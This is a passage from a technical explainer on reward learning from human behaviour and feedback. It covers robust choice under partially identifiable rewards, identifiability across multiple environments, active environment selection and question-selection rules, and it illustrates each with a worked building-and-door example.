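Their alternative is to measure the loss. They describe a use by a set of possible choices and a loss L(r, x), the cost of making choice x if r is the true reward. For a robot that needs a policy, the loss is the difference between the best achievable return under r and the return of the policy it follows. The robust choice is the one with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set ℛ. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the use:

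I = min over x of max over r in ℛ of L(r, x).

The definitions use rewards that depend on states, actions and time steps, but they still work when rewards also depend on the next state. Here are the losses in the building with the locked door.

| Choice | Loss if the true reward is right | Loss if the rival is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave directly | 0 | 4 | 4 |
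| Go through B with probability 4/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

If the robot must commit to one route, it should leave directly, and the uninformativeness is 4. If it can randomise, going through B with probability p, its expected loss is 5p under the true reward and 4(1 − p) under the rival. The two losses are equal at p = 4/9, which reduces the uninformativeness to 20/9, or about 2.2. This is an average, and on any single walk the robot still loses 0, 4 or 5. With the door open, going through B is best under both rewards and the uninformativeness is 0.

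Randomising also helps in the example with three actions. Taking action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and action 2 otherwise reduces the worst-case loss from Δ to Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the two actions equally, but this would lose 1/2 if the first reward is correct. When Δ is small, that is much worse than always taking action 1.

### What the robust choice depends on

The building has many more candidate rewards than two. Suppose the learner knows that β = 1 and that every step is worth between 0 and 10. The old behaviour then shows only that the route through B returned 4 more than the direct exit. Let b be the reward for the step from B to T, and x the reward for the step from B to the dead end. Locking the door changes the advantage of going through B to

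4 + 0.9(x − b).

If the learner is sure that the dead end is worth 0, the advantage ranges from −5 (when b is 10) to 4 (when b is 0). The true reward and its rival are the two extremes, so the losses in the table are still the worst possible.

If the dead end could be worth anything from 0 to 10, the advantage could be as high as 13. Leaving directly now risks losing 13, while going through B still risks only 5. A robot that must commit to one route should therefore go through B, the opposite of the earlier advice. If it may randomise between the routes, it can reduce its worst-case loss to about 3.6. Without a limit on the size of rewards, no choice would have a finite worst-case loss.

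The assumption about the dead end therefore matters more to the decision than any amount of data from the original building. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stricter assumption about how the data arose reduces the worst-case loss a learner can calculate, but may add an error it cannot calculate if the assumption is wrong. They accept this trade-off as long as the assumption seems realistic enough.

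The worst-case analysis assumes that the learner knows only which rewards are possible, not how likely each one is. A learner that can assign probabilities to the rewards could minimise its average loss instead. In the version with two candidates, it should go through B only if the rival has a probability above 5/9. Averaging gives less weight to far-fetched rewards, but data from the original building can never change the odds between two rewards that fit it equally well, so those odds have to come from other information.

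According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as though it were true, without estimating how much reward this might lose. Suppose the learner knows only that a particular policy is optimal. Copying that policy loses nothing, so the uninformativeness is 0. But the feasible set also includes a reward of zero everywhere, and a learner that picks it may follow any policy, including one that earns nothing under the true reward.

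This example also shows that a use can fail the sufficiency test and still have an uninformativeness of 0. The candidate rewards have different sets of optimal policies, so the data do not determine the set. But one policy is optimal under all the candidates, and a robot needs only that policy.

Sometimes the robust choice, the action with the smallest worst-case loss, is not optimal under any reward in the feasible set, the rewards consistent with the data. Suppose this set contains two rewards, one giving three actions the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other giving them 0, 1 and 0.5. Someone who must commit to one action should take the third, which loses 0.5 under either reward, while each of the others could lose 1. A learner that first selects one of these rewards and then optimises it would never choose the third action. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a reward leading to the robust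 choice may lie outside the feasible set, whereas earlier methods looked for one inside it.

### An algorithm for comparing two policies

Finding the robust choice can be a hard optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli do not expect one simple algorithm to handle every kind of feedback and use. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more one policy is worth to a person than another. It can combine near-optimal demonstrations, comparisons of routes, and comparisons of whole policies, as when a person watches recordings of two drivers and says which one drove better.

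The algorithm searches the feasible set for the largest and smallest possible differences, M and m, between the two policies' returns. The robust estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the range, (M − m)/2. In the building with the locked door and a worthless dead end, the advantage of B over the direct exit ranges from −5 to 4, so the robust estimate is −0.5, with an error of up to 4.5. When the door was open, the advantage was exactly 4, so the error was 0.

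The search is manageable because the difference in return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the rewards that fit the feedback form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. Rob-ReL repeatedly adjusts the reward to make the difference larger or smaller, and raises the penalty for any piece of feedback that the reward contradicts.

In practice the algorithm must estimate the policies, and the dynamics behind the demonstrations, from sample routes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance ε, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is within ε of the correct value. The number of sample routes it needs grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and time steps, and with 1/ε.

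The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback with slack. This rules out treating a demonstration as exactly optimal, because no policy can exceed the optimal return, which leaves no slack. The analyst must allow each demonstration to be somewhat suboptimal, and the guarantee requires more data as the slack shrinks. The algorithm also treats every comparison as correct, so a single mistaken answer could exclude the true reward.

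Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated three-lane road where an imaginary person, Alice, meets balls, squares and triangles. Her true rewards for them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps, and the true difference is 0.39.

The researchers generated one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of routes, all consistent with her reward. For simplicity, they gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics. It computed that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by twice as much, about 1.64.

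The estimate was much closer to the truth than its guarantee required, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers, let alone by how much. The width of the range is useful here because someone in charge of the project would see from it that they should collect more feedback before relying on the answer. The conference version of the paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (2026), tests the algorithm in numerical simulations.

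### Small average errors

With limited data, a learned reward can also be wrong in ways that more data would correct. Its average error is then a poor guide to how much a robot will lose by acting on it.

Suppose the door is open again, and the learner fits its reward to numerical scores that people give to each step of their recorded walks. It gets every step right except the direct exit, which it scores as 10 instead of 5. People with β = 1 leave directly on only 1.8 per cent of walks, so the total error averages 0.09 per walk. But the robot values the direct exit at 10 and the route through B at 9, so it leaves directly every time and loses 4 on every walk.

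If people chose more reliably, with β = 2, they would leave directly about 3 times in 10,000 walks, and the average measured error would fall even further, to below 0.002. The robot would still lose 4 on every walk. It chooses the route with the highest learned reward, so it tends to take steps that the learner has overvalued, even if they are rare in the data.

A bound on the reward error at every step would be more useful than a small average error. If the learned reward for each step in this building is within ε of the true one, the error is at most 1.9ε for the route through B and ε for the direct exit. The robot can therefore lose at most 2.9ε by choosing the worse route.

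### Predictions that do not need the full reward

Economists often infer preferences to predict how people will behave after a change, such as a new tax, and they call such a prediction a counterfactual. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark by Gillingham and colleagues (2022). Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate had varied too little for the researchers to learn the effect of a lower tax from past changes, so they estimated people's preferences under the existing tax and simulated the car market under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

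Such a prediction can be reliable even when the reward is only partially identifiable, as long as it passes the sufficiency test with g(R) as the behaviour after the change. If the scale of the reward is known and only shaping is undetermined, the prediction passes for a change that adds a known amount to certain rewards. The addition is the same for every candidate reward, so the candidates still differ only by shaping and lead to the same behaviour.

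Suppose someone pays people in the building a bonus worth 3 for leaving directly. Under both the true reward and the rival, the direct exit is now worth 8 and the route through B is worth 9, so the predicted share of people with β = 1 who go through B falls from 98 to 73 per cent. Both rewards also give the same answer for how much better off the bonus makes people, because shaping shifts each state's value by the same amount with or without the bonus.

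Other changes fail the test:

- **A proportional change.** Suppose something halves the reward for walking into B. The true reward for that step is 0, so nothing changes and 98 per cent of people still go through B. Under the rival it falls from 9 to 4.5, and only 38 per cent do.
- **A change in patience.** Suppose the discount falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The true reward values both routes at 5, so half of the people go through B. The rival still values the routes at 9 and 5, so 98 per cent do.
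- **A change in dynamics.** With the door locked, the true reward gives returns of 0 and 5, so fewer than 1 per cent of people go through B. The rival predicts 98 per cent.

The prediction about the bonus also depends on knowing β. If β is 2 and every reward is half as large, then without a bonus people behave exactly as before. But a bonus of 3 raises the value of the direct exit from 2.5 to 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the route through B, so only 12 per cent of people still go through B. Someone deciding how large a bonus to offer would therefore need to learn how people trade the bonus against the other rewards.

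## Can watching someone in several environments settle the reward?

Behaviour in one environment cannot rule out potential shaping. But the shaping terms depend on where each action leads, so if the dynamics change, an alternative reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may not fit the new behaviour.

For example, suppose the door from B to T is locked again, and the learner knows that reaching the dead end is worth 0. A person with β = 1 then leaves directly 99.3 per cent of the time under the true reward and 1.8 per cent of the time under the rival. Seeing them leave directly once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by about 55.

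This works only because the learner knows what the dead end is worth. If reaching it could be worth −10, the rival could still be a fully shaped version of the true reward, and no change of environment would rule that out.

Most theorems about several environments exclude such rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Under that assumption, locking the door from B reveals nothing, but blocking the way from A to B does help. Let x be the reward for heading to B, y the reward for the direct exit and b the reward for going on from B. In the open building, the logarithm of the odds in favour of heading to B is

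x + 0.9b − y = 4.

If heading to B now leads to a dead end where nothing more happens, the log odds become

x − y = −5.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.9b = 9, so b is 10. This matches the true reward and rules out the rival, in which b is 0. Watching a less patient person with the same reward would work too. With a discount of 0.5, the log odds give the equation x + 0.5b − y = 0, which again leads to b = 10.

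The two buildings do not determine x and y separately. Everyone takes exactly one of the two actions at A, so adding the same number to both rewards does not change anyone's behavior.

### Choosing tasks for someone who never errs

The equations above use the person's error rates, but someone who always acts optimally reveals only which route is better in each building. The learner therefore needs more buildings and has to choose them well. Suppose the learner knows that entering B and reaching the dead end are both worth 0, and can set the probability p that the door from B to T opens. The person goes through B when 9p > 5, so they switch routes at p = 5/9. If each new value of p halves the possible range for the switch, ten walks locate it to within about a thousandth. The switch point gives the ratio between the two remaining rewards, much as the lottery questions did earlier.

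*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that chooses environments in this way. According to Cao and colleagues, such a learner can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to positive scaling and an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) mentions only the constant, but optimal behaviour alone cannot determine the scale either.

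*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that a learner can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks and sees the person's whole policy in each. The learner may not always be free to choose the tasks. When an adversary sets them, the paper instead bounds the number of mistakes the learner makes. The adversary can keep setting tasks that reveal nothing new, but the learner can already do those tasks well.

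### Two environments can be enough when choices are noisy

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to settle the reward if the person's choices vary as the maximum causal entropy model describes. The learner must know β, the dynamics, the discounts and the choice probabilities in every state. The reward must depend only on the state and the action, and it must be the same in both environments.

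Suppose the environments have dynamics τ₁ and τ₂ and discounts γ₁ and γ₂. A rival reward fits the behaviour in both if it differs from the true one by shaping in the first environment and also by shaping in the second. The two potentials, Φ and Ψ, may differ, but they must change the reward by the same amount:

γ₁ E[Φ(S′) under τ₁] − Φ(s) = γ₂ E[Ψ(S′) under τ₂] − Ψ(s) for every state s and action a.

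Constant potentials always satisfy this equation, and they only add a constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant potential. Behaviour in two such environments determines the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition more simply, requiring that no non-trivial pair of shaping potentials fit both environments.

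The constant does not affect behaviour here because the theorem concerns a process that never ends. But it could matter in an environment where people can choose when to stop.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the condition consists of 40 equations in 20 unknowns, so most pairs of environments should satisfy it if their actions have sufficiently varied effects. But the definition does not make it easy to check a particular pair. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test. They write the equations as a matrix with a row for each state and action, and a column for each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

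rank = 2 × (number of states) − 1,

where the rank is the number of independent columns. With 10 states, the matrix has 20 columns, and 19 of them must be independent. For three environments the required rank is 3 × (number of states) − 1.

The matrix contains only dynamics and discounts, so an analyst who knows them can run the test before watching anyone. The test passed for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also passed for a 100-square grid where moves go astray at random, with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. In the same grid, it passed when only the discount differed.

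### Environments that are barely different

Passing the test does not mean the reward will be easy to estimate. Suppose the way from A to B turns out to be blocked on one attempt in a hundred instead of every time. The log odds fall only from 4 to 3.91, and the learner has to divide this difference by 0.009 to find b. An error of 0.1 in either log odds would change the estimate of b by 11, compared with about 0.11 if the way were always blocked. The learner would need about 5,700 walks just to estimate the log odds in the open building with a standard error of 0.1.

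Cao and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the equations magnify errors. A similar problem arises if the learner has to estimate the dynamics, because tiny errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated dynamics. It uses the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close the two environments come to leaving another tie besides the constant. If the estimated dynamics for each action are within ε of the true ones, this value must exceed

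ε × √(2 × number of actions) × (the larger discount).

With 4 actions and a discount of 0.9, it must be more than about 2.5ε.

We can also describe how different two environments are by comparing the reward changes each leaves invisible. In the building, a reward is a point (x, y, b) in three-dimensional space, and the invisible changes for each version of the building form a plane. Any change that lies in both planes stays invisible even after we watch someone in both versions. The planes meet at an angle of about 32 degrees if one version always blocks the way to B, but only about a quarter of a degree if that version blocks the way one time in a hundred.

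In general, the angles between two such sets of changes are called principal angles. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them to measure how well a reward learned in one environment will work in another. They credit a 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with conditions that are sufficient for this transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later wrote that their 2024 guarantee for recovering the reward required people to visit all parts of the state space often enough.

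### Preferences that no environment reveals

Some preferences remain hidden no matter how many environments the learner uses. Suppose the weather affects how people get around, but nothing they do affects the weather. Someone who loves sunshine might receive an extra reward of 100 on every sunny day. Their actions can't change today's bonus or the bonuses they can expect later, so the bonus doesn't affect their choices. This is still true if one environment is sunnier than another.

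Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else in the state. Economists often use models with such a component, such as market conditions. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the component really is beyond the person's control, but it would matter if a robot were choosing which city the person should live in.

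One response is to ask only whether the reward will work in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits behaviour in environments 1 and 2 gives the correct policy in environment 3 if and only if watching the person in environment 3 would not narrow the feasible set of rewards. Comparing the ranks of two matrices tests this condition. The test also helps with planning data collection, because it identifies environments where a demonstration would add no information.

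The researchers tested this on a grid where the wind pushes people around. Watching people under four wind patterns was enough to predict their behaviour under any other, even though the reward was never fully identifiable. They suspect the number of patterns needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

Another response is to restrict the form of the reward. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies outside its control. They compared two versions of the model, with productivity shocks of different sizes. The matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant required rank 799, so the reward could still change in 247 independent ways besides adding a constant. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. With only three weights to find, the same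 two environments determined the reward exactly, including the constant. Even without that assumption, the data would have been enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger shocks.

### Deadlines and new companions

Watching someone act under a deadline can provide some of the same information as watching them in a second environment. With one step left, a person's choice depends on the immediate reward and any final reward, while with ten steps left it also depends on the later rewards that the step makes available. If the final reward is known and the reward for each step does not change over time, the learner can compare these choices to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

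Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues (2021), give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant in a single environment. When the result of every action is certain, it is enough that the person can wait at the starting point and reach every other state from there, and that the deadline allows at least one more step than the longest of these trips takes.

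The method can fail if the environment forces people into a cycle. Suppose a job always alternates between day and night shifts. Adding c to the reward for each day shift and subtracting c/γ from the reward for each night shift would not affect any decision, because the worker cannot choose to work more of one than the other.

Other people are part of a person's environment, so changing someone's companions can reveal more about what they want. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a model in which each person receives their own reward plus a multiple of the average reward of the others in their group. The multiple is positive for someone who wants to help the others and negative for someone who wants to harm them. A learner that sees a person in only one group cannot always tell whether the person does something because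 they like it or because a companion likes it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis show that seeing a person in two groups can help in the same way as seeing them under two sets of dynamics. The learner can recover each person's own reward up to a constant if it knows how altruistic everyone is, it sees everyone in two groups, and every pair of groups passes a rank test like the one above. At best, this takes one extra person and three groups. The model assumes that the people know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

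### Choosing where to watch next

The rank tests show whether a set of environments is informative enough, but not how to divide a limited number of demonstrations among them. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed choosing environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. They reported that this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but the method has no theoretical guarantee.

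Villin and colleagues developed a method that does have one. The learner starts with a fixed list of environments and can request a demonstration in any of them. It tries to find a reward that works well in all of them by minimising the largest loss in any single environment. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the person acts for a fixed number of steps, and that the noise level of their choices is known.

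For each environment P, the method uses the curvature matrix described earlier, H_P, to measure how much a demonstration in P would reveal about each combination of weights. The combinations that behaviour in P can reveal form P's identifiable subspace, which the learner can calculate in advance. How much a demonstration reveals also depends on the person's weights. In the building, for example, a walk reveals most when the person is nearly indifferent between the two routes.

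The method then works as follows:

1. During a warm-up, the learner goes through the list in turn and collects demonstrations in each environment.
2. It estimates the weights from all the demonstrations so far. Each demonstration can affect only the combinations in that environment's identifiable subspace, which stops random variation from shifting weights that the behaviour cannot reveal.
3. It adds up the information from all the demonstrations to get a matrix H.
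4. For each environment on the list, it calculates the information gain, which is the largest value of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v) over all combinations of weights v. The gain is large if P would reveal a lot about something the learner still knows little about.
5. It asks for the next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, then repeats steps 2 to 5.

The information gain is a good guide because it also bounds the loss. Once the warm-up has provided enough data, the loss in each environment is, with high probability, at most a constant times its information gain, and the constant is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest information gain therefore has the weakest guarantee on its loss.

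The learner needs the warm-up because it uses its estimates of the weights to calculate the gain. With too little data, those estimates could be so far off that the learner would misjudge which environments are informative.

Suppose the list contains ten buildings. Nine are copies of the open building with differently painted walls, and in the tenth the way to B is blocked. The gain for each kind of building is one divided by the number of walks already observed in that kind. Round-robin selection, which goes through the list in turn, would put 90 of 100 walks in open buildings and 10 in the blocked one, so the largest remaining gain would be 1/10. Active choice would put about 50 walks in each kind, reducing the largest gain to about 1/50.

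Villin and colleagues' main theorem generalises this fivefold improvement. After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss under active choice is roughly proportional to

(dimension of the joint identifiable subspace) / (number of demonstrations),

whereas their bound for round-robin has the number of environments in place of the dimension. The list of ten buildings has a dimension of only two, because the buildings reveal two combinations of x, y and b between them. Adding more painted copies would lengthen the warm-up but would not otherwise weaken the bound for active choice. If there are fewer environments than dimensions, however, the bound for active choice is no better than the one for round-robin.

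An environment outside the list may also have a loss that no amount of data from the list can remove. For example, data from the two kinds of building can't show whether the same number has been added to both x and y. That number would matter in a building where the direct exit is a revolving door that returns half of the people to A, because they may have to choose at A more than once. The only remedy is to add an environment that reveals the missing combination.

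If the learner cannot wait for each result before arranging the next demonstration, it can choose all the environments in advance. In that case, it calculates the gains as though every weight were zero, which treats the person's choices as random.

### Tests on random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list contained ten environments, which differed from one another to a similar degree in some lists and unevenly in others. The learner received 100 demonstrations, one at a time, and they measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the average worst loss over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

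| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

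When the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, most of the benefit came from using several of them, and choosing carefully among them added little. Active choice divided its demonstrations much as round-robin did. When the differences were uneven, active choice concentrated on the environments that were informative about many of the others and on the one least like the rest. This reduced the worst loss by about a third compared with round-robin.

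A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the person's behaviour there. The reward transferred better than copied behaviour, as rewards are supposed to, only when it was learned from several environments.

The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee does not cover it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may begin with environments that reveal something new, so it would not need a separate warm-up. The guarantee does not fully explain why the version with a warm-up did well either. The warm-up it requires depends on the unknown reward, so they used a third of the demonstrations instead. With 20 states and 5 actions, the identifiable subspace would have well over ten dimensions, so the bound does not imply any advantage over round-robin on a list of ten environments.

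The second test used lists of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. The simulated person received a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst loss that round-robin reached after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up with the version without one after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. When someone walks to a goal, it may be unclear whether they like only the goal or also the squares on the way. If the goal is walled off, someone who liked those squares would linger on them. The simulated person instead moved at random, which showed that all the squares they could reach were worth the same to them.

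### From simulations to people

All the people in these tests were simulated, and their choices followed the model that the learner assumed. The environments were also small enough for a computer to list every state, and the rewards were linear in known features. Villin and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn the features in larger problems, but they have not tested this. Each time the learner updates the reward, it must also solve a planning problem for every environment it uses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many environments.

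The noise level matters because the learner combines choice probabilities from different environments. Suppose a person has β = 1 in the familiar building but β = 0.5 in the unfamiliar one, where the way to B is blocked. The log odds there would be −2.5 instead of −5, and a learner that assumed β = 1 would conclude that b is 7.2 instead of 10. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to people who depart from the assumed model, but the error grows in proportion to how far their behaviour is from optimal. If β is unknown but the same everywhere, the scale of the reward stays undetermined. Observing someone in more environments also does not identify an unknown planner.

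The person must also understand how the environment has changed. Someone who does not know that the door from B to T is locked will go through B as usual, and the learner will treat this as strong evidence that they like B. Telling people about the change, or letting them practise before recording what they do, could prevent this.

Actively choosing environments saves effort only if changing the environment takes less work than collecting another demonstration. Villin and colleagues give two examples: a robotics laboratory that can change an object's weight or friction, and a driving simulator that can change the road conditions. When nobody can change the environment, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as it changes by itself. They consider this especially relevant to economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. It works only if the person adapts to each change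 and their reward stays the same.

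## Which question should be asked next, and in what form?

When nobody can change the environment, the learner can put questions to the person instead, and it needs a rule for choosing them. The usual rule is to maximise information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward on average. If the learner gives probability pᵢ to reward i, its uncertainty (or entropy), measured in bits, is

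H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

This rule remains popular. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical for rewards represented by large neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, similarly describes active learning as choosing comparisons that make the estimated reward model more accurate on a limited budget.

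A question has no information gain if its answer cannot distinguish between any of the remaining rewards. Choosing questions by information gain therefore avoids asking about differences that the chosen kind of feedback can never reveal. But it treats all the differences that feedback can reveal as equally worth learning, including those that would not change what the robot does.

### Equal information, different uses

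Suppose the learner has narrowed the possible rewards in the building to three, all equally likely. The dead end behind the locked door is worth 0 under all three.

| | True reward | Rival reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to T | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A to T | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Best choice with the door open | Through B | Through B | Leave directly |
| Best choice with the door locked | Leave directly | Through B | Leave directly |

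Three equally likely rewards have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the person never errs, a question that isolates one reward leaves no uncertainty a third of the time and one bit otherwise. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the information gain is 0.918 bits whichever reward the question isolates.

We can measure the remaining uncertainty about behaviour by drawing two rewards independently from the learner's updated belief and calculating how often a robot would go different ways under the two. Before any question, this expected disagreement is 4/9, whether the door is open or locked.

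| Question | Isolates | Information gain | Disagreement, door open | Disagreement, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step from B to T worth more than nothing? | True reward | 0.918 bits | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Which complete route is better? | Third reward | 0.918 bits | 0 | 1/3 |
| A to B alone, or A to T? | Rival reward | 0.918 bits | 1/3 | 0 |

With the door open, the learner should ask about complete routes. The answer either identifies the third reward or leaves the true reward and the rival as candidates, and those two lead to the same behaviour. If the learner instead asks about the step from B to T, two-thirds of the time it is left with the rival and the third reward, which disagree half the time.

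With the door locked, the best question is whether the person prefers the step from A to B alone or the step from A to T, because it separates the rival from the two rewards that favour leaving directly. As before, a courier who thinks ahead to the fee at the exit could give a misleading answer. The learner can avoid this by asking the person to compare complete routes in the locked building, where nothing follows the dead end.

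If the learner does not know whether the door will be locked, it has to ask about both complete routes and single steps, and the two answers identify the reward exactly. Learning the whole reward is therefore reasonable when nobody knows how it will be used. It is also reasonable when the reward itself is being studied, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives research on animal behaviour as an example. For a learner that only needs a good policy, the paper uses a different criterion, so that demonstrations aren't used to measure exactly how bad a state is once the learner knows to avoid it.

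### Scoring a question by the similarity of the remaining rewards

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general rule. The designer first chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards, with parameters w and w′, are for the intended use. The learner then asks the question Q with the highest value of

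Σ over answers q of { E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)] }.

The averages are over independent draws of w and w′ from the learner's current belief. P(q | Q, w) is the probability of answer q if the person's reward has parameters w. A pair of rewards gets more weight if both make the answer likely, so the score is the average similarity of the rewards that would remain plausible after the answer.

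In the example, let f be 0 when two rewards lead to the same behaviour and −1 when they don't. With the door open, answering "yes" to the question about the step from B to T leaves only the true reward and contributes 0. Answering "no" leaves the rival and the third reward. Two of the nine equally likely pairs of draws contain one of each, so the numerator is −2/9. Dividing by the probability of "no", which is 2/3, gives a total score of −1/3. The question about complete routes scores 0.

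The formula saves computation because the learner can score every candidate question with the same draws from its current belief. Otherwise it would need a new set of draws for each possible answer to each question.

The rule uses draws from the learner's belief in place of the unknown true reward. For this to work, the learner must be able to represent some reward that predicts the person's answers about as well as the true one. The rule is also greedy, meaning that it chooses each question by looking only one question ahead. If answers have diminishing returns in a precise mathematical sense, a greedy rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible improvement, but Ellis and colleagues note that the usual criteria for choosing questions do not meet this condition.

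They show that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which f is the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to w after the answer. They also test three measures of similarity that are closer to how someone might use a reward:

- **Log-likelihood** measures how well each reward predicts the answers that the other would favour on a set of test questions.
- **EPIC distance** compares rewards after removing differences due to shaping and scale.
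- **ρ-projection** uses each reward to calculate Boltzmann choice probabilities over a set of routes, and then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The test questions and routes should come from the place where the robot will work, even if the learner has to ask its questions elsewhere. The true reward and the rival would look identical on test routes in the building with the door open, but routes with the door locked would show that they differ.

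### Three experiments with a change of domain

Ellis and colleagues compared their rule with information gain in three experiments, each of which applied the learned reward in a different domain from the one the questions covered. They simulated the person's answers with a Boltzmann model, setting β so that about 95 per cent of the answers agreed with the true reward.

The first experiment used artificial routes described by 15 features, whose weights the learner had to find. All the features followed standard normal distributions in the domain where the learner asked questions, but ten of them were always close to −1 or 1 in the target domain. Over 50 randomly generated true rewards, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions did significantly better than information gain on both measures, and each version did best on its own measure.

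In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted it to hold a spoon. The learner asked about the movements of a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for a Jaco arm. The experiment used 20 randomly chosen spoon positions and 100 random seeds. All three versions of the rule beat information gain on all three measures.

In the third experiment, the learner asked about the quality of Reddit comments in a forum for veterinary questions, and the researchers tested the learned reward on comments in a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as sentiment, reading difficulty and relevance to the original post. Across 50 random sets of weights, which stood for different views of good writing, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions again beat information gain. With more questions, the log-likelihood version came to do best even on the ρ-projection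 measure. The researchers suggest this may be because the learner looks only one question ahead.

They report improvements of up to 85 per cent over information gain. Some of this advantage may come from data from the target domain, which the new rule used and the information-gain rule did not. The experiments measured how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones, but not how much reward a robot would lose by acting on them. Although the Reddit comments were real, the preferences between them were simulated.

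### Asking about the most costly mistake

Another approach is to ask the question that could prevent the most expensive mistake. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, consider a robot that chooses paths by minimising a weighted sum of features. Let P be the best path for weights w, and let w′ be another possible set of weights. They define the regret of choosing P when w′ is correct as

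(cost of P under w′) / (lowest possible cost under w′).

The learner looks for two plausible sets of weights where the best path under each set scores poorly under the other. For each pair, it adds the regret of each best path under the other set of weights, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets. It shows the person the two best paths from the pair with the highest result.

In the building, we can measure regret as a loss of return instead of a ratio of costs. With the door locked, the possible losses for the true reward and the rival were 5 and 4, so this pair scores 9 before we multiply by the probabilities. The rival and the third reward score 7, and the true reward and the third reward score 0. The learner therefore asks the person to choose between the dead end and the direct exit, and the answer settles what the robot should do. With the door open, the true reward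 and the rival score 0, so the learner doesn't ask a question to tell them apart.

Wilde and colleagues illustrate the difference between learning weights and learning behaviour with a simulated car passing another vehicle. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared them with those of one user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the extra costs of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. Many different weights produced nearly the same driving, so estimating them precisely would have been largely wasted effort.

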